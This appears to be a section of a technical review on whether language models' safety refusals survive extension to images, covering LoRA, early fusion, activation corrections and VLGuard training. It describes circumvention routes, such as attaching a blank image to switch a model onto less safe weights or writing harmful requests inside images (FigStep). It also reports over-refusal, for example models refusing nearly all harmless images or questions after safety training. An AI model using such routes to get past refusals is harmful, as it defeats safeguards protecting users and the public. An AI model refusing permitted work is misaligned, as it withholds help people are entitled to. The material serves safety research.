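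It is difficult to choose learning rates that allow a fair comparison between LoRA and full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines' *lora primer*, a guide for users of the company's fine-tuning service, recommends a rate for LoRA about ten times the usual rate for full fine-tuning, so giving both methods the same rate would handicap one of them. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) gives an example in which models learned to classify prompts as safe or unsafe. After the researchers chose a better rate for each method, LoRA's accuracy rose by 1.88 points, full fine-tuning's fell by 0.56, and the result changed from inconclusive to equivalent. The task was classification, not retention, but a comparison of ASRs could change in the same way.

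Even a well-chosen learning rate doesn't prevent forgetting. In *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025), ordinary LoRA substantially reduced a model's performance on tasks it could already do. A penalty based on the curvature of the old loss, similar to elastic weight consolidation, recovered about four points of the lost performance.

### Comparing safety at equal capability

A model that has learned little from its new training has usually forgotten little too, so an undertrained adapter can look safer than full fine-tuning simply because it hasn't yet learned to understand images. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues argue in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) that researchers should choose a goal for the new task and tune each method to meet it before comparing safety.

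They fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models with LoRA on harmless text tasks and tested them on 1,840 unsafe requests. Safety generally worsened during the first two passes through the data and then improved, while accuracy on the new task usually peaked after the fifth pass. A researcher who stopped after one pass would have measured the models near their least safe point and before they were ready for use.

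Some models even became safer with training. After training on school mathematics, the most accurate version of Qwen3 4B gave harmful answers 8.5% of the time, down from 27.0%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rate rose from 5.1% to 6.9% after training on mathematics but fell to 3.6% after training on science questions.

Lee and colleagues measured Llama 2 Chat's large loss of safety after a single pass through the image data. Longer training might have restored some refusals or erased more. Nobody can infer which from text tasks, and the mechanism behind the recovery is unknown.

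Lost capability can also raise the measured rate of harm, because a judge model may label incompetent replies harmful. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B on multiple-choice questions with single-letter answers, and the model then answered many unsafe requests with a single letter too. Llama Guard labeled many of these meaningless replies unsafe, and the measured rate of harmful answers rose from 27.0% to 48.7%. The training had damaged the model's ability to hold a conversation, but single-letter replies don't help anyone commit a crime. Many image datasets also call for one-word answers, so the same labeling error could affect studies of extended models.

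The choice of test can also reverse the conclusion. After Llama 3.1 8B was trained on school mathematics, it was safer than the original on SorryBench but less safe on a set of harmful requests from another benchmark, BeaverTails.

A fair comparison of LoRA and full fine-tuning for image extensions would start both from the same backbone and data, tune the learning rate for each, and compare refusals when both models score the same on image tasks. It would also have to check that the answers make sense. Zong and colleagues come closest by holding the backbone and data fixed, but the results on rank and learning rate suggest that a different setup could change which method looks safer.

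### Effects on a model's wider values

Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, looked beyond refusals to the attitudes a model expresses in ordinary answers. They used LoRA to train Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model that already accepts images, on photographs of faces paired with questions and racist answers. Because the data were deliberately harmful, the study shows that an adapter can change a model's values, but not whether ordinary image training does so.

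They then asked the model about unrelated subjects, using 250 everyday photographs and 150 text-only prompts. The model answered every question three times. A judge model gave each answer a misalignment score from 0 to 100, and only the worst answer to each question counted.

On the photographs, the original model scored 1.4. It scored 39.1 after training with a rank-8 adapter, 70.7 at rank 128, and 71.4 at rank 256. The harmful attitudes had thus spread well beyond questions about race, and higher-rank adapters spread them further, although raising the rank from 128 to 256 made almost no difference.

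The text-only scores were much lower, at 1.2 for rank 8 and 41.2 for rank 128. The rank-8 adapter was active for typed prompts too, but the model answered them about as well as before, so testing only typed prompts would have missed the damage. The harmful behavior came from image training and carried over only partly to text, which is the reverse of the usual concern about transfer.

The effect of rank is less certain than the scores suggest, because Gulati and Raval used the same learning rate and scaling factor at every rank. Higher ranks may just have allowed larger weight changes. They also instructed their judge to choose the higher score when in doubt. It gave a 95 to one response in which the trained model described a skydiving scene unrelated to the picture. Some of the measured misalignment may therefore be the kind of incoherence that misled Llama Guard.

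They also report that a mixture with only 10% harmful examples raised the score to 39.12, with an error of 1.51. They give the same two figures for the rank-8 adapter trained on entirely harmful data. The match may be a coincidence, or one of the results could be a copying error, so the 10% finding needs replication.

The damage was harder to undo than to cause. Training the rank-128 model on about 2,000 harmless examples from a different subject lowered its score from 70.7 to 40.8. Subtracting a misalignment direction from its activations lowered the score to 50.4 at best.

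### Adapters that switch off for typed prompts

Because LoRA leaves W stored unchanged, developers can restore the original model by leaving out BA. Microsoft built this into Phi-4-Multimodal, which Microsoft's *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025) describes. For each weight matrix, the computation is in effect

W' = W + s × BA

where s is 1 when the prompt contains the new kind of input and 0 when it is only text. The model has one adapter for images and another for speech. The image adapter also handles prompts that combine a picture with a spoken question.

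The backbone is Phi-4-Mini, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters. Microsoft froze it after completing its language training, so it would already have had any safety training. The image adapter adds 370 million parameters and the speech adapter 460 million, not counting the encoders and connectors. These adapters are not very small. The speech adapter has a rank of 320, so for a 3,072 by 3,072 matrix it trains 21% as many numbers as the matrix contains.

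When s is 0, a typed prompt goes through exactly the same computation as in Phi-4-Mini. The model therefore fully retains Phi-4-Mini's behavior on typed prompts, as it would with a frozen backbone and a connector, however large the adapters are. This works only if the adapters stay separate, because permanently adding BA to W to save computation removes the original text path.

The design seems to sacrifice little image performance. Phi-4-Multimodal averaged 72.0 on 15 tests with images or video, compared with 68.7 for Qwen2.5-VL 3B and 73.3 for the 7B version. These models have different backbones and training data, so we can't infer from the scores how the same model would have done with full fine-tuning. Still, Phi-4-Multimodal shows that a developer can keep the text path intact and build a competitive vision model.

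Whether the backbone's safety behavior transfers to images and speech remains a separate problem, because the adapters are active whenever an image or recording is present. Microsoft included safety examples in both the image and the speech training. For some of the speech data, it also used Phi-4-Mini's replies to written transcripts as training targets. If any of the questions were harmful, this would have passed on the backbone's refusals.

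Switching adapters also lets users choose which weights process a request, though they may not know it. The model uses its original safety-trained weights for a text-only request but switches to the adapted weights when the same text comes with a blank image. If the model refuses less often with the adapted weights, anyone can avoid the safer weights by attaching a blank image. Developers can check for this by sending the same harmful requests with and without a blank image and comparing the refusal rates.

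## Early fusion: one network for all inputs

Early fusion processes words and images in one shared network from the first layer. Developers either train this network from random weights or convert a finished language model. Only a converted model can lose earlier safety behavior, because a network trained from random weights starts with none.

### From a picture to tokens

Meta's Chameleon, released in 2024, turns pictures into tokens much like those for words. A separately trained image tokenizer converts a picture into a series of vectors, then replaces each vector with the closest entry in a fixed list called a codebook. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Vision as a Dialect*, give the general rule for this step:

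z_q = argmin_c ‖z − c‖²

Here z is a vector from the picture, and c runs through the codebook entries. Suppose the codebook contains only (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and z is (0.9, 0.2). The squared distances are 0.85, 0.05 and 1.45, so the tokenizer chooses the second entry. The network receives only that entry's index.

These numbers join the vocabulary alongside the words. A prompt with a picture becomes one list of tokens, and the network looks up a vector for each and sends them all through the same layers. The training loss also treats both kinds alike:

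L = −Σ log p(uᵢ | u₁, …, uᵢ₋₁)

Each u may be a piece of a word or a piece of a picture, so the network learns to predict image tokens as well as read them. A decoder can then turn the predicted image tokens into a picture.

Rounding every vector to a codebook entry loses detail. Han and colleagues found that this hurts performance most in tasks such as reading text in images. Failing to read that text can again make a model look safer than it is.

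### Native models without a codebook

Newer models often don't use a codebook. In *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025) cut each picture into 256 patches and used a single linear map to turn each patch into a vector for the network. The vectors can take any value, so they aren't rounded.

"Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models" defines a native multimodal model as one trained from scratch on all its inputs at once, without a pretrained language model or image encoder. A native model need not use early fusion. The paper compares early-fusion models with late-fusion models, which are also native but have a separate image encoder. In the late-fusion models, the encoder and the language network both start from random weights and learn together.

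### Why developers choose early fusion

Shukor and colleagues trained 457 models, most with between 300 million and 4 billion active parameters, and measured how well the models predicted held-out text, captions and documents that mix text with pictures. With the same amount of computation, early and late fusion reached about the same loss, though early fusion did slightly better in small models. Increasing computation tenfold lowered the loss by about 11% in both designs.

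Early fusion's main advantage was efficiency. For a given amount of training compute, the best early-fusion model had fewer parameters and trained on more data, so the finished model takes less compute to run. Early-fusion models also trained faster and used less memory. After fine-tuning, a 1.5-billion-parameter early-fusion model averaged 47.6% on five sets of questions about images, compared with 46.8% for late fusion. These models are small, and high-resolution images would make the sequence much longer, so the efficiency gains may not hold for the largest systems.

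The study also compared training from scratch with continuing from a text model trained on more than 2 trillion tokens. The network trained from scratch caught up on captions after fewer than 100 billion tokens of mixed data, but on text and mixed documents it might need up to 1 trillion. Training from scratch can still take less compute overall if the original text model's training is counted, but a developer who already has a good text model has a strong reason to convert it.

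### Safety training after fusion

Retention of safety behavior doesn't apply to a network trained from scratch, because there is no earlier text model to compare it with. Developers add safety training once the network can handle both text and images, so they can include harmful requests in both forms. Later training can still erase the learned safety behavior, as in any other model.

In *Does Unification Come at a Cost?*, Peng, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested Chameleon alongside Emu3, which also turns pictures into tokens. They list Chameleon as safety-trained and Emu3 as not. A judge model sorted the answers into unsafe answers, explicit refusals and other safe answers. The attack success rate (ASR) in the table is the share of unsafe answers.

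| Harmful request | Chameleon, ASR | Chameleon, refusals | Emu3, ASR | Emu3, refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed, no picture | 0.2% | 45.6% | 80.8% | 2.1% |
| Harmful text, harmless picture | 0.4% | 99.1% | 71.4% | 1.1% |
| Harmless text, harmful picture | 1.1% | 94.4% | 70.9% | 1.1% |
| Harmful text and picture | 0.9% | 98.5% | 41.1% | 2.0% |

Chameleon and Emu3 both process pictures and words as tokens in one network, yet their attack success rates differ by 40 to 81 points, so early fusion alone doesn't make a model safe or unsafe. Safety training probably explains much of the gap, though the models also differ in their data and perhaps in their starting weights, since Peng and colleagues list a Llama backbone for Emu3 and none for Chameleon.

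Chameleon's ASR with pictures may be low because the model learned to refuse any request that includes a picture, rather than because its safety behavior transferred well. It refused fewer than half of the typed requests and nearly everything that came with a picture. It also refused 93.0% of a further set of requests in which the picture and the text were each harmless and only the combination was dangerous. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image refused 13.1% of that set and still gave few unsafe answers (8.0%).

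Its score on MMBench, a general test of image understanding, was 24.5%, the lowest of all the models tested, which fits this explanation. Peng and colleagues describe its behavior as indiscriminate refusal, but some of the low score could come from poor vision. The safety tests contain only harmful requests, so they can't measure over-refusal directly.

### Converting a safety-trained text model

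Tar is the clearest example of conversion. Han and colleagues built it from Qwen2.5-Instruct, a text model already trained to follow instructions and decline harmful requests. They added 65,536 image tokens to the model's vocabulary and initialized each token's vector as a transformed copy of an existing word vector. Images therefore entered the network in a form related to words, unlike the output of GLM-5.2's connector.

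They then trained the whole network on about 100 million examples. Two-fifths were for reading images, two-fifths were for generating images, and one-fifth was plain text. A second stage used another 4 million examples. Both stages were full fine-tuning on a much larger scale than in the LLaVA experiments, so the weights may move too far for the curvature at the starting point to predict the damage.

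Peng and colleagues report before-and-after measurements for Tar and three other models built on Qwen2.5-Instruct. All received the same 630 harmful requests as typed text.

| Converted model | Starting model | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tar-1.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 3.2% | 11.6% |
| Harmon | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 3.2% | 18.9% |
| Show-o2 | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.9% | 9.7% |
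| Tar-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.9% | 25.7% |
| BAGEL | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.9% | 46.3% |

Every converted model became less safe on text. Errors by the judge model can't explain differences this large, since it agreed with human labels on 97.6% of answers to these typed requests. A much larger judge model rated nearly the same share of all answers on this task unsafe (22.2%, compared with 21.7% for the original judge).

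The loss of safety is not proportional to the loss of general knowledge. Show-o2's MMLU score fell by 24 points, from 74.1% to 49.9%, while its ASR rose by about 8 points. BAGEL's MMLU score fell by only 7 points while its ASR rose by 44 points, so a developer who checked only general knowledge would have judged BAGEL the better-preserved model.

Refusal counts would also have been a misleading measure of safety. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct explicitly refused 27.3% of the requests and answered most of the others harmlessly. Show-o2 refused 51.9% but still gave about five times as many unsafe answers. Conversion seems to have damaged Show-o2's ability to answer risky requests harmlessly more than its tendency to refuse them.

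Only Tar is a direct test of converting a text model to early fusion. *Emerging Properties in Unified Multimodal Pretraining* (Deng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes BAGEL, which uses an image encoder and a connector to read images, and a complete second copy of the language model's weights to generate them. In a smaller experiment, this separation gave lower losses than sharing one set of weights, which suggests that reading and generating images pull the weights in different directions. The separation didn't protect BAGEL's refusals, probably because the original copy, which handles typed text, also continued to train.

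BAGEL's starting model is also uncertain. Deng and colleagues call it "Qwen2.5 LLM" without saying whether it was the instruction-tuned version, while Peng and colleagues list the instruction-tuned version. If BAGEL started from the version without safety training, much of the safety behavior it appears to have lost was absent from the start.

The same problem affects another of their comparisons. Janus-Pro had an ASR of 34.0% on typed requests, compared with 2.1% for DeepSeek-VL-7B-Chat, and they treat the gap as a possible effect of combining image reading and generation. But Janus-Pro's language model was a base model without safety training. DeepSeek-VL-7B-Base, a connector model built on the same base, had an ASR of 34.1%, so the design made almost no difference among models without safety training.

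### Why converted models stop refusing

Peng and colleagues also measured how likely each model was to begin its answers to the 630 requests with a token typical of a refusal. The combined probability of these tokens was 94% in Qwen2.5-7B, 17% in Tar-7B and less than 0.01% in BAGEL. This fits the evidence that safety training acts mainly on an answer's opening words.

They suggest that learning to generate varied images and text makes the model's predictions less concentrated, which weakens its refusals. BAGEL's predictions did become much less certain, but Tar-7B still gave its most likely first token an average probability of 86%. Any model that stops refusing will also give refusal words a low probability, so the measurement shows that refusals weakened but not why. The 94% is also hard to reconcile with Qwen's explicit refusal rate of 27.3%, perhaps because the list of refusal tokens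 includes words that also begin harmless answers.

A large loss of safety behavior is not inevitable. Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a connector model from the same Qwen2.5 family, had an ASR of only 1.0% on the same typed requests. It had its own safety training, whereas Peng and colleagues note that the converted models generally received none after conversion. The table therefore shows what happens when developers convert a model without repairing its safety behavior, and we can't tell from it how much damage would remain after they tried.

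### Do shared weights carry safety from text to images?

One argument for early fusion is that a network with shared weights should represent a written bomb recipe and a photographed one in similar ways. If so, training it to refuse the written recipe should also teach it to refuse the photographed one.

Zhu and Wu (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Fusion Pathways in MLLMs*, compared how picture and text information mix in three connector models and three models they classify as native. Their classification depends on how a model learns to process pictures, and a native model doesn't have to be trained from scratch. The picture vectors began changing much earlier in the native models than in the connector models, where they changed little in the early layers and were reshaped later, after the text vectors had adapted.

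To test whether these differences mattered, Zhu and Wu added random noise to either the early or the late layers. Early noise lowered the native models' MMBench scores by 21 to 24 points and the connector models' by 9 to 13. Late noise lowered the native models' scores by 11 to 14 points and the connector models' by 18 to 20. Pictures and words thus seem to interact sooner in native models. That could let a harmful picture reach the layers involved in refusal in a more familiar form, but the study didn't test refusals. Zhu and Wu also found that picture representations became more similar across all six models in the deep layers, so the advantage of mixing pictures and words early may be small.

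Shared weights don't guarantee that a skill learned in text will transfer to other modalities. In *Cross-Modal Forgetting and Transfer in Unified Multimodal Post-Training*, Colasurdo, Slobozhan and colleagues (2026) used low-rank adapters to teach Janus-Pro-7B some Welsh from text. This training closed only 3% of the gap between the model's English and Welsh performance at generating images. Refusal might transfer more easily than a language, since the model may already recognize harm in both text and images. The test also measured image generation, not image understanding. Still, the result is strong evidence against assuming that shared weights are enough for transfer.

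Tar comes in two sizes with the same design and training recipe. Tar-7B's ASR was 25.7% on typed requests, 22.5% on harmful text with a harmless picture and 22.9% on harmful pictures. For Tar-1.5B, the figures were 11.6%, 44.9% and 49.9%. Safety behavior was similar across inputs in the larger model but much weaker with pictures in the smaller one. Both models have shared weights, so weight sharing can't explain this difference. The requests differed between the three tests, so the figures don't measure transfer precisely, but both models received the same requests.

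### Text and images in commercial models

In *UniSAFE*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) made the requests more comparable. They wrote descriptions of harmful outcomes and turned each one into a typed request, an image-based request and a request that combined text with an image. The table gives the ASR for each form when the model answered in text.

| Model | Typed | Image | Text and image combined |
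|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.2% | 5.5% | 12.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 36.4% | 26.5% | 36.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 48.7% | 47.3% | 43.6% |
| Janus-Pro | 50.3% | 22.6% | 36.3% |
| Show-o | 15.5% | 0.0% | 5.3% |

GPT-5 was about as safe with images as with typed text, though its ASR doubled when the harm depended on both the image and the text. The similar results suggest good transfer, but they don't require early fusion, since Qwen2.5-VL, a connector model, also had similar ASRs for typed and image-based requests. Qwen2.5-VL answered nearly half of the requests harmfully in every form, so similar results across inputs don't show that a model is safe.

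Show-o's 0.0% reflects harmless answers rather than refusals. The judges also rated the risk of each response, giving 0 to a refusal, 1 to a harmless answer and 2 or 3 to a harmful one. Show-o averaged 1.00 on image requests, so it must have answered essentially all of them harmlessly, probably because it didn't understand them. GPT-5 averaged 0.42, which implies that it refused roughly two-thirds.

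The commercial results are weak evidence about the effects of shared weights. Deng and colleagues point out that the developers of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 have not disclosed their techniques, and outsiders know little more about the models' successors. Commercial services also add filters around the model. Lee, Cho and colleagues found that both the models and the systems around them refused requests, so a low attack success rate may reflect a filter rather than how the network combines its inputs.

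When asked for pictures, GPT-5 had an ASR of 26.4% to 34.8%, depending on the task, far above its rates for text answers. The picture and text tests covered different harmful outcomes, so some of the gap may reflect the choice of requests. But Peng and colleagues argue that open models that generate images have a structural problem, because the part that produces the picture has no easy way to refuse.

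A fair test of the shared-weights argument would need early-fusion and connector models with the same size, training data and safety training. Shukor and colleagues' paired models come close because they differ mainly in how images enter the network, but none of them had safety training. Researchers could train both models in each pair to refuse the same typed requests, then present those requests as images. This would show whether early fusion improves the transfer of refusals from text to images.

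## Why a refusal that survives on text can fail on images

A model can answer a harmful request about a picture even though it still refuses harmful requests in text. It learned to refuse from typed requests, which produce activations within a certain range. A picture can move the activations outside that range, where the same weights produce an answer instead of a refusal.

Suppose a model refuses whenever its activation along the refusal direction reaches 3. A typed request for a weapon recipe produces an activation of 4, so the model refuses. When a photograph accompanies the same request, the activation is only 1, and the model answers. The model has fully retained its refusal on text, but the refusal hasn't transferred to requests with images. Restoring the old weights wouldn't help, because they never changed.

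### The same weights with and without a picture

In *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2025) attribute unsafe answers to a shift of this kind. They tested three models built on Vicuna, mainly using VLSafe, a set of 1,110 harmful typed requests, each paired with a harmless photograph that the model doesn't need in order to answer. They gave the models each request alone, with a written caption of the photograph, with the photograph, and with a blank image. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct judged the answers. The table's last two columns give the attack success rate (ASR) with the photograph after a correction to the activations.

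| Model | Request alone | With caption | With photo | With blank image | With photo, shared correction | With photo, per-request correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5 7B | 1.91% | 5.52% | 61.53% | 56.87% | 5.41% | 3.15% |
| LLaVA 1.5 13B | 0.68% | 1.25% | 31.80% | 38.51% | 4.95% | 0.79% |
| ShareGPT4V 7B | 4.13% | 5.32% | 57.09% | 52.36% | 1.91% | 1.46% |

Describing the photograph in words hardly affected LLaVA 7B's refusals, but showing the model the photograph raised its attack success rate (ASR) to 61.53%. A blank image raised the ASR nearly as much, so the photograph's content can't be the main cause. Forgetting of safety training can't be the cause either, because each model used the same weights with and without the picture. The gap was smaller on a set of 330 jailbreak prompts, where LLaVA 7B's ASR was 12.73% for the prompt alone and 21.52% with a photograph.

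Liu, Shang and colleagues also compared the top-layer activations of the last token in prompts with and without images. The two groups formed separate clusters when plotted along the two dimensions in which the activations varied most. This is weak evidence on its own, since any model that uses an image must represent the prompt differently when one is present.

It's also unclear why the shift weakens refusals. Liu, Shang and colleagues suggest that the backbone isn't optimized for the shifted activations, because developers train the vision and language parts separately. But LLaVA's language model did train on images, and nearly every image example showed an assistant complying, so it may have learned to associate images with compliance. Testing a model whose backbone was frozen during image training would help separate these explanations. The effect also depends on the model, since Qwen3-VL-2B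 refused harmful requests more often when they came with a blank image.

### Moving the activations back

If the presence of a picture causes the failure, removing its effect should restore the refusal. Liu, Shang and colleagues estimate the effect with a meaningless picture, such as a blank one, and calculate

h* = h_photo + α(h_text − h_blank)

Each h is the activation of the last token at one layer. h_photo comes from the request with its real picture, h_text from the request alone, and h_blank from the request with the meaningless picture. α is the strength of the correction.

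To continue the earlier example, let an activation's first entry be its position along the refusal direction and its second entry describe the picture's content. If h_photo is (1, 3), h_text is (4, 0) and h_blank is (1, 0), then with α = 1 the corrected activation is (1, 3) + (4, 0) − (1, 0) = (4, 3). The first entry rises from 1 to 4, which is above the refusal threshold again, and the second stays at 3, so the model keeps its information about the picture.

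The correction requires no training. One version calculates the difference for each request, which takes extra computation. It lowered LLaVA 7B's attack success rate from 61.53% to 3.15%, close to the rate for the typed request alone. The shared version uses the main direction of the differences across a set of requests. A shared direction taken from VLSafe also lowered the attack success rate on the jailbreak prompts, from 21.52% to 6.06%.

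The correction worked best when applied to every layer. In one comparison, correcting all 32 layers of LLaVA 7B gave an attack success rate of 4.32%, compared with 16.94% for layers 5 to 24 alone. Setting the correction strength α to 2 moved the activations so far that the model malfunctioned. At normal strength, the per-request version lowered LLaVA 7B's ScienceQA score from 68.03% to 66.14%. The tests included no harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, so the effect on over-refusal is unknown.

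These results are much stronger evidence than the clusters, because changing the activations changed the behavior. But VLSafe is an easy case, since the typed words alone make each request harmful. If the test picture is the blank image, h_photo equals h_blank, and with α = 1 the formula returns h_text. The correction may therefore restore the model's response to harmful words without helping it recognize harm that appears only in a picture.

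### Text refusal directions on images and video

A refusal direction calculated only from text prompts can still carry information about harmful images. In *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026) calculated such directions inside several vision-language models from text requests the models had refused or answered. They then asked the models to caption harmful and harmless images while amplifying the part of each activation along the direction. At most layers, this made the models refuse harmful images more often than harmless ones.

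The method also caused over-refusal. At one layer, it made Gemma 3 4B refuse 96.4% of harmless images, because images of every kind produced activations with a large component along the refusal direction. Harmful content changed that component only slightly.

Suppose a harmful photograph scores 10.4 along the direction, a harmless one 9.8 and a plain colored rectangle 10. Amplifying these scores pushes the model toward refusing both photographs. Subtracting the rectangle's score leaves 0.4 for the harmful photograph and −0.2 for the harmless one, so their scores now have opposite signs. D'Incà and colleagues similarly subtracted the average activation from randomly colored images.

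Their full method, MARS, works at one layer, which they choose using typed prompts and the colored images. MARS pushes the activation toward refusal if the score after subtraction is positive and leaves it unchanged if the score is negative. The length of the push is the distance from the activation to the closer of two averages, one for refused typed prompts and one for answered ones. MARS does this only for the first token of the answer.

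| Model | Harmful images refused, before | Harmful images refused, after | Harmless images refused, before | Harmless images refused, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2% | 43.3% | 0.1% | 1.3% |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.2% | 68.1% | 0.1% | 7.3% |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 11.2% | 70.4% | 0.5% | 10.3% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 14.2% | 78.5% | 0.1% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 22.9% | 51.1% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

Without the subtraction, Molmo2 refused 97.1% of harmful images and 99.2% of harmless ones. MARS also increased refusals of harmful videos paired with harmless typed prompts, but the size of the increase varied by model. Qwen3-VL's refusal rate rose from 28.8% to 88.2%, while InternVL3.5's rose only from 4.7% to 11.9%. Four of the models kept their scores on MMMU, a test of college-level questions about images, but Qwen3.5's fell from 50.8% to 38.2%.

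A factual caption of a violent picture may do no harm, so more refusals don't necessarily make a model safer here. Some of these models may have had safety training with images, which could have brought their responses to pictures closer to the text direction. The experiment therefore can't show that safety training on text alone would produce such a signal.

The two studies conflict less than they first appear to. Both describe a large shift that any picture causes, whatever its content, and both use a meaningless picture to remove it. Harmful content causes a separate shift along the text refusal direction. That second shift may be too weak, compared with the general one, to trigger a refusal, but strong enough for a correction to detect and amplify.

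The direction of the general shift is less certain. *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs* (2025) finds that even blank images push activations toward the side associated with safe requests. *Dynamic Token Reweighting for Robust Vision-Language Models* (2025) similarly measures how far a picture moves a request from refusal toward permission. D'Incà and colleagues found pictures on the refusal side, yet their uncorrected models refused fewer than a quarter of the harmful images. Evidently, a high score along the text direction isn't enough to make a model refuse when there is a picture. The single fixed threshold in the weapon example is therefore too simple. Later layers may respond to how a picture's score compares with the scores of other pictures.

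### Training on harmful and harmless pictures

Developers can also train the model to refuse harmful requests that involve pictures. Zong and colleagues built the VLGuard dataset for this purpose. Its training set has 2,000 images, 977 harmful and 1,023 harmless, covering privacy, risky behavior, deception and hateful speech. A version of GPT-4 that accepts images wrote the instructions and answers.

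Each harmless image is used twice, once with a harmless instruction and a helpful answer, and once with a harmful instruction and a refusal. Each harmful image is used once, with an instruction and an answer that explains why the content is harmful. The 977 harmful and 1,023 harmless images therefore give 3,023 instruction–response pairs, about two-thirds of which teach the model to decline.

They used VLGuard in two ways. In mixed training, they added it to LLaVA 1.5's ordinary image training, where it made up about 0.3% of the data. In later training, they fine-tuned the finished model on VLGuard and 5,000 ordinary examples, and repeated this with a text-only safety dataset in place of VLGuard. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for the 7B model. FigStep tests the model with harmful requests written inside the image.

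| Test | Original LLaVA | VLGuard, mixed | VLGuard, later | Text-only safety data, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain typed requests (AdvBench) | 6.45% | 0.19% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Typed requests with a forced opening | 78.27% | 10.58% | 13.08% | 8.90% |
| Harmless image, harmful instruction | 87.46% | 0.90% | 0.90% | 85.13% |
| Harmful image | 72.62% | 0.90% | 0.23% | 56.57% |
| FigStep | 90.40% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 87.00% |

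The text-only data eliminated harmful answers to plain typed requests, but the attack success rate was still 85.13% when a harmful typed instruction came with a harmless picture. The same thing happened with VLSafe. VLGuard fixed both problems, even though all its examples have images.

Over-refusal rose only moderately, from 8.8% of XSTest's harmless questions in the original LLaVA to 17.6% after mixed training and 19.2% after later training. Both trained versions still refused fewer of these questions than LLaVA's backbone, Vicuna, which refused 26.0%. They also gave fewer harmful answers than Vicuna to the typed test requests.

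Zong and colleagues used keyword matching to identify refusals, which could exaggerate the improvement because VLGuard teaches the model to use stock refusal phrases. But when three human evaluators compared responses to harmful prompts, they also preferred those of the trained LLaVA models in at least 90% of comparisons.

After training on 500 images, none of them about privacy, the model also refused all the harmful privacy images in the test. It may have learned a general idea of harm, or it may have become more likely to refuse any image. Only tests with harmless images can distinguish these explanations.

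### When text-only safety training helps

Text-only safety training sometimes works on images. Ding, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models* that training on a different text-only safety dataset reduced FigStep's attack success rate against LLaVA 1.5 13B from 50.0% to 3.6%. It helped InternVL2.5 8B much less, reducing the rate from 38.8% to 30.6%. VLGuard reduced both rates to 0%.

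The studies used different safety data, mostly different models, and different measures of success. On FigStep, the original 13B model had an attack success rate of 50.0% when scored with Llama Guard 3, which Ding and colleagues used, and 92.9% when scored with Zong and colleagues' keyword matching. Some of the answers in Zong and colleagues' experiment may therefore have been harmless or irrelevant.

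In the three models that Ding and colleagues tested, text-only training reduced general image scores by 1 to 2 points on average. Later training on VLGuard reduced them by 2 to 11 points, depending on the model.

Safety behavior can also fail to transfer to a new kind of answer. Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, gave five models the same images and harmful questions but asked for either a written answer or the location of something in the picture. The location could be a point or a box, which a robot or a program might act on. Average refusal rates were 31 to 59 percentage points lower for locations than for written answers, depending on the kind of harm.

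After Qwen3-VL 8B was trained with safety examples for written answers only, its written refusals on a set of directly harmful requests rose from 78.0% to 86.5%, while its refusals to give a location fell from 9.7% to 1.8%. Safety examples for locations improved both kinds of refusal. Adding pictures to the safety data therefore doesn't guarantee that refusal will extend to everything the model can do with a picture.

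### Mixed, sequential and preference training

Lee and colleagues also tried VLGuard on their extended Llama 2 Chat, whose safety had deteriorated badly during image training. They either mixed the safety data into that training or trained on it afterwards, which they call sequential training.

One experiment used a different backbone, Tulu 2, which has the same architecture as Llama 2 but no earlier preference training that could confound the result. The model was trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to make the better answer more probable relative to the worse one. One set of pairs was text only, and the other included images.

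| Version | ASR, typed requests | ASR, requests with images | Refusal of harmless typed questions | Image understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat, extended | 54.4% | 96.2% | 19.6% | 64.3% |
| With VLGuard mixed in | 44.8% | 3.1% | 21.2% | 64.1% |
| With VLGuard afterwards | 0.7% | 0.7% | 73.2% | 42.3% |
| Tulu 2, extended | 64.7% | 95.4% | 14.4% | 65.3% |
| With text-only preference pairs | 40.9% | 90.8% | 18.8% | 63.4% |
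| With image preference pairs | 19.5% | 14.0% | 42.0% | 61.3% |

Mixed training made the model much safer with images but did little for typed requests, the reverse of the usual transfer failure. The average ASR for typed requests here depends mostly on jailbreak prompts, which may explain why it is higher than the near-zero ASR Zong and colleagues found on plain typed requests after mixed training. On SorryBench's more direct requests, mixing in VLGuard lowered the ASR from 26.2% to 15.8%.

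The mixed version also has a weakness that the 3.1% average for images doesn't show. Its ASR was 0.4% on MM-SafetyBench and 0% on FigStep, but 39.5% on SIUO, which pairs images and text that are harmless separately but dangerous together. Sequential training reduced the SIUO rate to 7.2%.

Sequential training had the lowest attack success rate (ASR), but its effect on over-refusal is harder to judge because Llama 2 Chat already refused nearly as many harmless questions before the extension. The effect was clearer when the experiment was repeated on Vicuna, which over-refused much less to begin with. Sequential training raised Vicuna's refusals of harmless questions from 25.3% to 92.8%.

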